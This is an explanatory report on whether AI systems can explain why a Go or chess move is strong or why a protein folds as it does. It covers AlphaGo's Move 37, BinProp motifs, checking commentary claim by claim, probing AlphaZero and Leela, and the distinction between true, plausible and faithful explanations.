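# Can AI models be trained to explain why a Go move is strong or why a protein folds as it does?

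## The question, the systems, and what "why" can mean

A Go engine is a computer program that plays Go at or above the level of the best human players. A folding model is a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its building blocks. Go professionals train with engines, and biologists work with folding models. An engine outputs a move and some numbers, and a folding model outputs a set of coordinates, but neither outputs an explanation. To get explanations in words, researchers have tried training language models to play and comment, joining language models to folding networks, and analyzing the inner workings of networks to see what they compute. Whether any of this has succeeded depends on what the explanation is supposed to explain, because a correct account of why a move is strong can have nothing to do with why the engine played it.

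### Move 37

The best-known example of an AI giving an answer without a reason comes from March 2016, when AlphaGo, an engine from the London company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest professionals in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to enclose more territory. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone. This type of move was familiar, but AlphaGo played it farther from the edge than players thought sensible. One commentator put the stone on his demonstration board, then moved it because he assumed somebody had entered it wrongly. Lee took twelve to fifteen minutes to reply (accounts differ). He lost the game, and lost the match 4–1.

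David Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, was watching from the control room. According to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a reporter's account from Seoul, he had no more insight into the move at the time than any other spectator. He later found in the program's records that AlphaGo had estimated a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a human would play the move.

This figure explains less than its fame suggests. It describes how human players move, and within the program it counted against move 37. AlphaGo played the move anyway because of its own evaluation, for which it gave no reasons. Silver said the program had found the move "through its own process of introspection and analysis", a description that includes no feature of the board.

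AlphaGo's skill is hard to explain because it emerged from training, not because anyone hid how the system worked or wrote especially complicated code. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) describes a system built from fairly standard pieces, most of them familiar to the students in her reinforcement learning class at Cornell. She largely agrees with the DeepMind engineer who called it "really a very, very simple program". Developers write the training procedure, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) observes that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result.

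Later accounts of the move conflict. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), a co-founder of DeepMind, calls the move decisive because a hundred or so moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The main developer of KataGo, the open-source engine that Go players now generally regard as the strongest, rated the move less highly in an online forum thread, *what was so great about move 37*. A recent KataGo network assigns the move a probability of about 25% before any look-ahead. The evaluation of the game hardly changes over that move and the next two or three, and both players had other moves about as good.

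The developer's version is better supported, even though it comes from a forum comment and relies on a different network. Anyone can download KataGo and repeat the check, whereas Hassabis gives neither a variation nor an evaluation. A stone may well turn out to be useful a hundred moves later even though no person or program foresaw it. More important for this report, the developer also thought that probably nobody can explain the move in words in any practical way, because it rests on a general feel for which positions are preferable. He thought an attempt would struggle to be more than "curiosity-stopping".

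### What a Go engine takes in and gives out

Stones in Go never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Players call a group alive if the opponent cannot capture it and dead if its owner cannot save it. In chess, counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* points out that in Go every stone has the same worth and the lead depends on which groups survive and which connect, so older programs could not reliably estimate who was ahead. Go also has about 250 possible moves a turn, compared with 35 in chess.

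*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program that takes in the board as a 19 × 19 image. A policy network turns the image into a probability for every legal move. The researchers trained this network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the expert's next move, and it was right 57% of the time on positions not used in training. A value network turns the image into a single number estimating who will win.

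Tree search then combines the two. The program runs many simulated lines of play from the current position. At each step of a simulation it picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average evaluation of the lines that have gone through this move so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of earlier visits. A move that the policy network favours therefore gets an early bonus, which shrinks as visits increase. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the value network evaluates it, a fast playout to the end of the game gives a second estimate, and the program uses a mixture of the two to update Q for every move along the path. When the search ends, the program plays the move with the most visits. Google DeepMind's public description,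 in which the policy network "selects the next move", is a little loose, because the search selects the move, guided by the policy network's probabilities.

The formula helps explain move 37. Silver and colleagues had also trained a stronger policy network by self-play, but the search worked better with P taken from the network that imitated humans, presumably because humans choose a more varied set of promising moves. This is why AlphaGo's records give the probability that a human would play the move. With P at one in ten thousand, the bonus is tiny, so if the match version worked like the published one, the move's visits must have come from Q, meaning favourable evaluations of the positions that followed. KataGo learned by self-play, so its 25% does not estimate human behaviour and does not contradict AlphaGo's figure.

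Silver and colleagues also show all the information AlphaGo gives about a single move, using one from an informal game against the European champion Fan Hui. It includes the value of each possible next position, the averages from the search, the policy network's probabilities, the share of simulations each move received, and the principal variation, which is the sequence of best moves the engine predicts for both sides. (Fan played a different reply from the predicted one, but said afterwards that he preferred AlphaGo's.) KataGo adds a predicted margin in points. The principal variation comes closest to a reason, since a player can follow it on the board. But it ends at a position the engine rates as good, and that rating is also just a number.

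Even the strongest human players can only partly check a Go engine's judgement. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, as The Korea Times reported in *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the match he had said that winning an even game was "currently impossible". According to KataGo's developer, professionals can still occasionally out-calculate the best engines in sharp tactical fights, but nobody outplays them in long-range judgement. A player can test a tactical explanation by reading out the moves, but an explanation of Move 37, which was a matter of judgement, is much harder to check. Professionals were still copying AlphaGo's unfamiliar openings in tournaments by 2017, although no one fully understood how some of them led to a win, according to Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017).

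### What a folding model takes in and gives out

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and cells use twenty standard kinds. Biochemists call each link a residue and write the chain as a string of letters. Most chains fold into a characteristic shape, in which a few local patterns recur. In an alpha helix, the chain coils. In a beta strand, it lies almost stretched out, and strands can line up side by side to form a sheet. A beta hairpin is two strands joined by a tight turn, so the chain doubles back along itself. Explaining why a given stretch forms a hairpin rather than a helix involves physics and evolutionary history.

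The folding model takes in the string of letters. *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) uses ESMFold as its example. ESMFold first uses a language model trained on protein sequences to convert each residue into a list of numbers. A stack of 48 processing blocks, called the trunk, then refines two tables, one with an entry for each residue and one for each pair of residues. A last module converts both tables into 3D coordinates. Other models, such as OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, start from an alignment, which arranges the sequences of related proteins in rows.

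AlphaFold outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each residue along with the coordinates. The score estimates how closely the local structure will agree with an experimental one. A biologist who sees a low score knows to be wary of that region, but she can't tell from the score what is wrong with it.

A protein-structure model has no counterpart to a Go engine's principal variation, since it does not work through a tree of alternatives that one could inspect afterwards. But an experiment can show whether its predicted structure is right, while a Go move is usually checked with another engine. Go also has professionals with decades of practice, whose sense of what makes a good reason has some value. Sharkey and colleagues, by contrast, cite predicting structure from sequence as a problem that humans cannot solve at all. A biochemist can check an explanation of a fold against the textbook,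 but she has no skill of her own at the task to draw on.

### Two questions in one word

We can ask why a Go move is strong or why an engine played it. The first question is about Go, and its answer would be the same if nobody had ever built an engine. Answering it gives an explanation of the fact. The second question is about a program, and answering it gives an explanation of the prediction, meaning the engine's choice and evaluation of a move. The same distinction applies to proteins. We can ask what makes the chain fold into a hairpin, or what in the model led it to predict one there.

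Research papers tend to explain either the move or fold itself or how the model produces its output. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) try to explain in words why one move is better than another. They look for what becomes true on the board after the better move but not after the other, and they state that they do not measure whether the answer reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. Lu and colleagues change the numbers inside a folding model and check whether a hairpin appears in the output. Their results would still be findings about the model even if real hairpins formed for quite different reasons.

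Within explanations of the prediction, Sharkey and colleagues distinguish why a model made one particular decision from how it solves a whole class of problems. Silver was looking for the first kind of explanation when he searched the records. Finding the second kind, by working out what AlphaGo's network had learned to recognise in positions generally, would have been a much larger task.

With a strong engine, it is easy to confuse why the engine chose a move with why the move is good. An essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, recalls that people used to explain the moves of early chess programs in psychological terms: the program did not understand the centre, or it liked to move its queen. These remarks explained the program's choice without giving any reason to think the move was good. As the programs improved, people stopped making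 such remarks and explained moves only by what they achieve. Because training favoured whatever won games, a move's strength has some bearing on why the network rates it highly. But the network may have responded either to what makes the move good or to something that merely tends to accompany good moves, and the move's success does not show which.

### True, plausible, faithful

In this report, an explanation is true if it gives the actual reason the move is strong or the protein folds as it does. It is faithful if it accurately reports what caused the model's answer, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. An explanation can have any of these properties without the other two.

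In an invented Go position, an engine playing Black puts a stone on the left side. The move is strong because it narrows the escape route of a White group in the centre, and White will have to use a turn to rescue that group about forty moves later. But the engine rated the move highly because its value network treated a different White group, in the corner, as dead when it can live.

"It builds territory on the left" will satisfy most club players, but it is false, since White can invade there, and it had no part in the engine's evaluation. "It will make White lose a turn in the centre, forty moves from now" is true, but the network did not respond to it, and a reader who cannot see that far ahead has little reason to believe it. "The White corner is dead" is faithful to what the network responded to, but it is false, and a strong player who sees how the corner lives will reject it at once.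 Such a mistake is plausible, because exact tactical calculation is the weakest point of modern engines, according to KataGo's developer.

Suppose a folding model correctly predicts that a stretch of an invented protein forms a beta hairpin. Two oily side chains next to the turn hold the real hairpin together, but the model predicted it because the stretch opens with four residues that often open hairpins in its training data. A biochemist might readily accept a third explanation, that positive charges on one strand attract negative charges on the other, since such pairs stabilise many real hairpins. If replacing the charged residues changes neither the hairpin nor the prediction, that explanation is only plausible. The explanation based on the oily side chains is true, though the biochemist may find it unsatisfying and the model ignored them. The explanation based on the four opening residues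 is faithful to the model, but it doesn't explain why the protein folds.

An explanation can also be both true and faithful, when a network relies on what makes its answer right and someone describes that well. Whether a true but unfaithful explanation still counts as the model's reason is a question for the philosophy of reasons.

### Who does the explaining

The reporter in Seoul noted that he had been unable to ask AlphaGo itself about the move. AlphaGo outputs probabilities and evaluations, and no setting turns these into sentences. A developer could add a component that produces words, but it would need its own training, and its explanations would need checking, just as a person's would.

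A language model can instead learn the task itself, so that the same network plays the move (or predicts the structure) and writes the commentary. This is attractive because the network that explains the answer also contains the computation that produced it. But the move and the commentary are separate outputs, and unless training rewards agreement between the commentary and the computation behind the move, the model can learn to play from one set of cues and comment from another.

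A language model can also work alongside a specialised network, and what it can explain then depends largely on what information the network gives it. Press and Golubev supply their language models with continuations from Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. These are good material for explaining why a move is strong, but a language model that receives only moves and evaluations can only infer what happened inside the engine. Receiving the engine's internal activations would at least give it the relevant evidence.

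Finally, an explanation can come from an outside analyst, a person or program that studies the network by experiment. Lu and colleagues work this way, as Silver did in the control room with cruder methods. Sharkey and colleagues describe a general procedure in which the analyst breaks the network into parts, forms hypotheses about what each part does, and tests them. The analyst's explanations have no special connection to the network, so their credibility depends entirely on the tests.

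### What the training signal could be

Training a network requires a way to score its outputs. AlphaGo's policy network was scored against the moves experts played, and its value network against the results of games. Folding models are scored against experimentally determined structures. No comparable archive exists for explanations. Human commentary on human games is plentiful, but for a move like AlphaGo's move 37, nobody has a correct explanation to compare a model's attempt with.

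Developers could train a model on human commentary, or ask readers which of two explanations they prefer and reward the model for the winner. Both methods favor plausible explanations. These may also tend to be true when readers can check them, but readers often can't check explanations of the strongest engine moves. In those cases, a convincing false explanation is rewarded as much as a convincing true one.

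A better way to judge an explanation is by what it enables someone to do. The person who started the forum thread on move 37 had never played Go, and he offered up to $100 for an explanation. Ideally, it would let him look at a series of similar boards and pick out those where such a move was a good idea. Press and Golubev use a similar idea to score explanations in chess. They give a language model four positions that follow from the better move and keep its advantage, and four that follow from a weaker move. The model then proposes a motif, which is a small program that checks whether a board has some property and returns true or false. The researchers run the motif on 24 new positions. Eight follow from the better move, eight follow from the weaker one, and eight begin with the better move but lose the advantage later. The score is the lowest of the motif's accuracies on the three groups.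 "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups perfectly and still fail, because the pawn is also there after the advantage is lost.

Computing this score doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. Eight current language models, asked directly for motifs, averaged between 3.1% and 17.3%, so it is hard to score well through fluency alone. Press and Golubev use the score only for evaluation and train no model on it, though nothing obvious prevents its use as a reward. A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is true, because a motif can reliably accompany an advantage without causing it. The score is also only loosely related to plausibility. Titled chess players preferred the higher-scoring explanation in 60.8% of 232 choices, with a confidence interval that just includes an even split. Press and Golubev extended their method for finding motifs to Go, but these figures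 are for chess.

A training signal for faithfulness has to come from the network whose answer is being explained, because neither readers' preferences nor success on new positions measures it. Lu and colleagues found the direction in ESMFold's internal numbers that encodes electric charge, and pushed the two arms of a helical region towards opposite charges. The model then predicted hairpins in some of the places where it had predicted helices. The explanation "the model predicted a hairpin because the two arms carry opposite charges" therefore has a testable implication, that changing the internal record of the charges will change the output. A trainer could reward an explainer for explanations whose implications hold up, again without having a correct explanation in advance. But an explanation has to be definite enough to imply an experiment. "The resulting shapes feel good in the long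 term", which is roughly what KataGo's developer thinks one can honestly say about move 37, is not yet specific enough to identify which numbers to change.

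## Why a move is strong, and why the engine chose it

A single move changes little on the board, and its strength depends on the positions that can follow it. Press and Golubev point out that a chess player can be ahead in material and still be losing, because the opponent can force checkmate. To explain why a move is strong, one has to describe the positions it leads to and how they differ from those another move would have led to.

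The engine's principal variation contains some of these positions, but it is only one line, so it doesn't help once the opponent plays something else, or in the next game, when the position is different. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand, who said that players can still disagree with an engine but have "lost the ability to explain why". A player needs an idea she can reuse, meaning a property that the good continuations share and the worse ones lack, and that she can look for on a new board.

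### Ideas that separate good continuations from bad ones

BinProp (short for "binary properties") is Press and Golubev's method for finding such ideas automatically. It begins by building a library of motifs, the small true-or-false programs that the two researchers also use to score explanations. Stockfish sorts 200,000 positions from strong players' online games into two equal sets. In one set the player to move is clearly better, and in the other he is clearly worse. A language model then writes a motif *f*, and BinProp computes

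Δ(f) = (share of winning positions where f is true) − (share of losing positions where f is true).

"The player to move is ahead in material", for instance, is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, so its Δ is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if its Δ is above one percentage point and it doesn't largely repeat an older motif. If more than 70% of the winning positions where the new motif holds also satisfy an older one, BinProp keeps only the motif with the higher Δ. The language model receives the result, often with positions on which its motif went wrong, and proposes another. The library is finished after 100 rounds. The method involves no training, so the language model doesn't change.

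To explain a particular move, BinProp compares it with a weaker one. For the chess tests, Press and Golubev took 100 positions from master games in which the best move gave an advantage of about one pawn and the alternative gave up at least three quarters of a pawn. Stockfish plays on from both moves, for at least three moves by each side, until neither king is in check and no capture of material is imminent. From there it branches into several plausible continuations. End positions that keep the strong move's advantage are the positive examples, and those that follow from the weaker move are the negative examples. BinProp scores each motif in its library by how well it fits, meaning that it is true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones. It multiplies this score by Δ and returns the motifs with the highest products. A language model turns these motifs into sentences, and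 a script checks facts such as where the pieces stand.

The third group in Press and Golubev's scoring test contains positions that begin with the strong move and then lose the advantage. They call these nearby negatives. To make one, they follow a good continuation almost to its end and replace the advantaged player's last move with a weaker one, so the board looks very much like a positive.

A motif is tested on three groups of eight unseen positions. It should be true in the positives and false in the negatives and nearby negatives, and its score is the lowest of its three accuracies. Without BinProp's help, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggested for one position that an advanced White bishop attacks a square next to Black's king. This motif scored 87.5%, so it was right about seven of the eight positions in its worst group. Anthropic's Fable 5, also without BinProp's help, suggested that White has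 a queen on d1 and Black has one on a5. This fitted the examples the model had seen, but it was also true in all eight nearby negatives. Even if it was right about every other position, which would make its average accuracy 67%, its score is 0.

BinProp raised the average score of all eight language models in the study, in both chess and Go. The table gives the average percentage scores over 100 positions in each game.

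| Model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1 | 29.6 | 15.9 | 31.4 |
| Opus 5 | 4.9 | 29.1 | 19.0 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 | 25.4 | 18.1 | 30.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 | 23.3 | 14.1 | 29.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9 | 21.6 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3 | 21.4 | 5.1 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2 | 17.4 | 10.9 | 26.4 |

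These percentages are useful for comparing motifs that describe something on the board, but 30% does not mean that 30% of the explanations are right. A motif that gave random answers, independently for each position, would average about 35%, which is higher than any average in the table, because it would usually be right about two to four of the eight positions even in its worst group. Motifs about real features of the board can do worse than chance because the positions within a group resemble each other. Such a motif tends to be right or wrong about a whole group at once, and one group that is entirely wrong brings the score to zero. A trainer who used the score as a reward would have to stop the model from earning it with motifs that respond to arbitrary details.

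The motifs also differ in how much they explain. One by Opus 5 detects an enemy knight with few safe squares or an enemy bishop trapped by its own pawns, and a coach might well say the same. Fable 5 got the highest average, but 19 of its 20 motifs combine several ideas. One of them can be true because of a profitable capture, pressure on a weak pawn, a far-advanced pawn that no enemy pawn can stop, or an attack on the king. This motif separates good positions from bad ones quite well, but "you will have one advantage or another" is not much of an explanation. BinProp reduces the problem by writing its sentences from whichever part of the program returned true. However, the score depends only on what the program returns, not on the sentences, so a reader may not learn the idea that produced the score.

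For Go, Press and Golubev replaced Stockfish with KataGo and measured the advantage in points. Models they asked directly often relied on fixed locations, such as three Black stones on a particular segment of the board. BinProp's motifs were more general. One estimates territory from the density of nearby stones, and another compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties. These ideas are much more basic than the general feel for positions that KataGo's developer thought move 37 was based on.

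The two researchers tried BinProp on move 37. They played out four moves for each side after AlphaGo's move and after each of KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives, and found three motifs that hold after move 37 but not after the others. This is weak evidence, because with dozens of motifs to choose from, some will separate one short line from three others by chance. And if other moves were about as good, as KataGo's developer found, a motif that appears only after move 37 can't explain an advantage over them.

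The 232 choices by fifteen titled chess players also compare BinProp with direct prompting, because the same language model wrote both explanations in each pair, one by each method. The players preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of their choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no preference. When two players judged the same question, they agreed only 63% of the time.

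BinProp uses the engine's moves and evaluations but not its internal computations, and Press and Golubev do not claim that their score measures how the engine chooses moves. "Black's king will come under pressure" can be a good reason for a move even if nothing in Stockfish corresponds to pressure on a king.

### Checking commentary one claim at a time

A motif is a program that anyone can run, but most explanations of chess moves are prose, which can contain simple errors. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find these errors. A language model splits a commentary into small claims and checks each one with chess programs that look up where the pieces stand, what they attack and how Stockfish evaluates the position.

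One commentary praised a queen move to e4 because it put the queen in the centre, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared to break in along the e-file. Only the first claim was true, although the sentence sounds like something a strong player might write. The queen did not attack b4 from e4, and a pawn on e5 blocked the file.

Hebbar and colleagues collected commentary from six language models on 325 moves. GPT-5.4, a predecessor of the OpenAI models in the table above, got 22.0% of its checkable claims wrong when it worked from the position alone. With access to Stockfish and the other chess programs, its error rate fell to 9.2%. The error rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 10.8% to 7.5%. With these programs, the models rarely put pieces on the wrong squares any more, and most of the remaining errors were about whether a tactical idea works.

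Getting the facts right did not always help the models find the point of the move. For 125 of the moves, Hebbar and colleagues had a list of the ideas that a strong human annotator had mentioned. GPT-5.4 covered 44.6% of these ideas without tools and 44.0% with tools, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved from 30.1% to 57.2%. Gemini with tools did best, at 60.9%. These figures may be somewhat too low, since each list comes from a single annotator and a commentary gets no credit for a sound idea that the annotator didn't mention.

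The models also explained bad moves as if they were good. Of 265 moves that were clearly sound or clearly bad, 41 were bad. Without an engine, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, but most of them were sound, and it missed most of the bad ones. With the engine, it criticised 43, including all 41 bad moves. A model that can't tell a blunder from a good move can still write fluently about the blunder's purpose, so fluent commentary is not evidence that a move is good.

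The checking method has gaps. Its judge, GPT-5.4 with chess tools, missed 21% of a small set of claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked as wrong. Without the tools, it missed 48%. The error rate also excludes claims that no program can decide, such as many statements about long-term strategy. The method is still clearly better than asking a language model for an overall grade. Kim and colleagues (2025) used such a grader in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, with human commentary and engine analysis to help it. When Hebbar and colleagues gave it 264 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable claims were wrong, it rated 39.8% of the commentaries at four or more out of five for relevance.

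Hebbar and colleagues tested their method only on chess. In Go, a program could check claims about liberties and captures just as easily. A claim that Black has more influence in the centre, the kind commentators make about moves like move 37, would be much harder to check.

### Plans that a player can follow

Cui and colleagues test an explanation by giving it to a player. An engine first builds a small tree of continuations, with its own best move at each of the player's turns and three strong replies at each of the opponent's. A language model turns this tree into a written plan. A person or another language model then plays out the position using the plan. At every turn, the test tries several opponent replies and continues with the one the player handles worst. Stockfish evaluates the final position, and a formula converts the evaluation into a probability of winning.

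OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, averaged 0.622 on 100 chess puzzles without help and 0.813 with a plan it had written from the engine's tree. Perfect play would have scored 0.877. When o3 received the tree as data, it reached 0.851, so some information was lost in the written plan. A correct tactical theme, such as "fork" (an attack on two pieces at once), may not tell the player which move to make. Being given the names of the relevant themes did not help o3, though it modestly helped a weaker model.

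Plans also helped people. Thirty students solved puzzles from a chess manual, sometimes with the manual's own explanation and sometimes with one by o3.

| What the students had | Against the opponent's best reply only | Against three possible replies |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| The manual's explanation | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| o3's explanation | 0.604 | 0.513 |

Perfect play would have given 0.722. o3's explanations did slightly better than the manual's when the opponent followed the main line, and slightly worse when the opponent could deviate. The students' results varied so much that this ordering is uncertain, but it fits the worry that an explanation based on a principal variation can cover the expected line very well and still give the player little guidance outside it.

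Press and Golubev converted the claims in plans of this kind into motifs and scored them on their own test. The plans scored 2.4%, slightly below the 3.1% that Fable 5 got when asked directly. The low score does not make the plans bad explanations, because the two tests measure different things. A plan covers how to meet each reply in one position, while a motif has to hold across many positions, and a student who wants to improve needs some of both. Cui and colleagues repeated their automated test in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found a similar gain, but they did not repeat it in Go.

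Here, a plan counts as faithful if a player can recover the engine's moves from it. This requires less than accurately reporting what caused those moves, because a writer who saw only the engine's search tree could still produce an excellent plan.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

To find out why an engine chose a move, researchers have to look at the numbers inside its network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues did this in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learns by playing against itself, without human games, and they wanted to know whether it had still learned concepts that human players use. The researchers included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

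They began by writing each concept as a function of the position. The function for the bishop pair, for example, returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions came from an older version of Stockfish, which computes scores for things like mobility and king safety. For each concept and each of the network's layers, they trained a probe, which in the simplest case is

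g(z) = w · z + b,

where z is the list of activations in that layer when the network processes the position, and w and b are the weights that the probe learns. Training uses up to 100,000 positions and adjusts only the probe, never AlphaZero. If g(z) then comes close to the concept's true value on new positions, the layer contains information about the concept in a form that is easy to read off.

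A probe can succeed even if the network hasn't learned the concept, because the input contains the whole position and the concept may be easy to compute from it. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on the raw input and on the activations of an untrained network. For many concepts the probes did much better on the trained network, so AlphaZero does compute many things that human players have names for. The improvement typically began after about 32,000 of the million training steps and levelled off around the tenth of the network's twenty layers.

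McGrath and colleagues caution that their method shows correlation, not causation. Information can be present in a layer without affecting the output. They also studied the network with its search switched off, although AlphaZero uses both to choose a move. Some human concepts also fit less well as the engine improved. Stockfish's measure of threats, for example, became easier to read from the activations during training and then harder again. AlphaZero may have replaced this measure with something better, or started storing the same information in a form that a simple probe can't read.

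For Go, *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin et al., 2022) took its concepts from players' comments on about 10,000 games. It used probes to predict, from a network's activations, whether the human comment on a position would mention a term such as *atari*, which means that a group has only one liberty left. The probes had some success both on a network that imitated human players and on one trained by reinforcement learning, and they did best in the later layers. Comments are only a loose guide to whether there is an atari on the board, but this method works for concepts that nobody has managed to write as a function.

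Probes can also supply the concepts for a written explanation. Kim and colleagues trained probes for 21 concepts on Leela, a chess engine built on AlphaZero's design, ranked the concepts for a given move, and had a language model write its commentary around the top five. This ties the commentary to the engine's activations, which BinProp does not attempt. In Press and Golubev's test, with Fable 5 as the writer, the method scored 5.1%, slightly above the 3.1% for direct prompting. For one knight move, it identified a centralised knight, which is correct but explains little about why the move is strong. The commentary may also be unfaithful, because the probes detect concepts that are present in the network, and these need not be the ones that decided the move.

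### New concepts without names

Probes of this kind can only find concepts that somebody has already thought of. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack. Like BinProp, their method contrasts good continuations with worse ones, but it does so inside the network. AlphaZero's search produces a line that it prefers and others that it rejects. If the preferred line follows some idea, then something in the activations should be consistently stronger along that line. Schut and colleagues therefore look for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

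v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the line,

where z⁺ stands for the activations on the preferred line and z⁻ for those at the same step of a rejected one. When the idea is to prevent something, the inequality runs the other way.

Many candidates that satisfy this are useless, or apply to only one position. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers filtered them. They first checked whether each concept could be taught. They took a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that rarely chose the final version's move in positions where the concept applies. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for those concepts about as well as activations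 from AlphaZero's own games.

Four top grandmasters tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each tried to solve a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and then tried new positions that called for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

Each set had only 12 or 16 positions, so these percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it. The fourth grandmaster got one more position right after the lesson. The sets may also have differed in difficulty, and no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions between the two tests. It is reasonable to conclude that the grandmasters learned something, but less certain that they learned the concepts being taught.

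In one of the positions, White would naturally develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats it to e3. The detour takes White an extra move, but the pawn on h6 weakens Black's king. In one important line, White can then give up the queen and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster had chosen the natural move, and after seeing AlphaZero's lines he wrote that the bishop move "is clever as it provokes h6". Before the lesson, he had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the four positions for this concept. Afterwards he found two out of four.

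In this example, the grandmaster produced the explanation. AlphaZero supplied the moves and evaluations, and the method selected the examples. The concept has no name. Schut and colleagues describe another one as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and add that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying. So a strong player can learn what an engine knows without anyone putting it into words. This helps grandmasters, but it is less useful to an amateur who can't infer the idea from a few lines of play.

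It is also unclear whether these concepts cause AlphaZero's choices. Schut and colleagues tested causation for some well-known strategic themes. When they pushed the activations in the direction of a theme, AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles that called for it. But those directions came from labelled human examples, not from the new concepts. The evidence for the new concepts is that they separate the lines AlphaZero prefers from those it rejects, and that a weaker network and four grandmasters could learn from the examples.

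### Looking ahead without a search

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, went further towards identifying causes. They studied Leela's network with the search switched off, in positions that have a single clear winning line. To test whether the network chooses moves from general features of the position or works out what comes next, they used activation patching. They altered a position slightly so that the winning line no longer worked, then copied activations for single squares from the altered position into the network's run on the original. Most squares made little difference, but the square where the player's *following* move would land often had a large effect on the network's choice of current move. A simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead from the activations with 92% accuracy.

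In these positions, "Leela chose this move because of the follow-up on that square" can be a faithful explanation, since changing the network's record of the follow-up changes its choice. Cruz (2025) later studied the same network and found signs of look-ahead as far as seven moves, though this depended heavily on the position. Both studies concern chess, and one would most expect look-ahead in tactical positions with one best line, so they provide little evidence about a quiet move like move 37.

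### A textbook reason that is false of the engine

Go is the clearest case where the textbook explanation of a good decision is correct but the engine must have reached the decision another way. Strong Go engines often misjudge a group whose stones form a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones. The ring may be running out of liberties and about to be captured, while the engine still rates it as safe and plays elsewhere. Researchers discovered this by training a program to beat KataGo, and amateurs have since learned to beat engines the same way without a computer's help.

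When an engine correctly leaves an ordinary group alone, a commentator will say it did so because the group has plenty of liberties. That may be exactly why the decision is right. But players count a ring's liberties in the same way as any other group's, so an engine that evaluated groups by the textbook rule should have no trouble with the ring. The network must be relying on cues that usually agree with the rule, or on a way of computing it that fails when a group closes on itself. Either way, the commentator has explained why the decision was sound, but not how the engine reached it.

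Ordinary games would not reveal this, because the textbook rule and the network's evaluation agree in nearly all of them. A probe for liberties could do well on those games, and a commentary that passed every factual check could still be wrong about the engine. An analyst has to find positions where the rule and the evaluation differ, and finding the ring took a program trained only for that task.

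## Language models trained to play and to explain their play

A language model can choose a move and explain it in the same response, whereas a separate commentator cannot see how the engine evaluated the position. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups published models that do this in Go or chess. The best play about as well as professionals, but their explanations are often vague or wrong, partly because a program can check a move far more easily than an explanation of it.

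### Comments learned from a chess forum

The first commentary models commented on moves but did not choose them. In 2018, Jhamtani and colleagues trained one on comments that members of an online forum wrote about their own chess games. They sorted chess comments into six types, including those that describe a move, judge its quality, compare it with other moves, or explain the plan behind it. The model's comments were short and safe, such as "I hit his knight" and "A good move."

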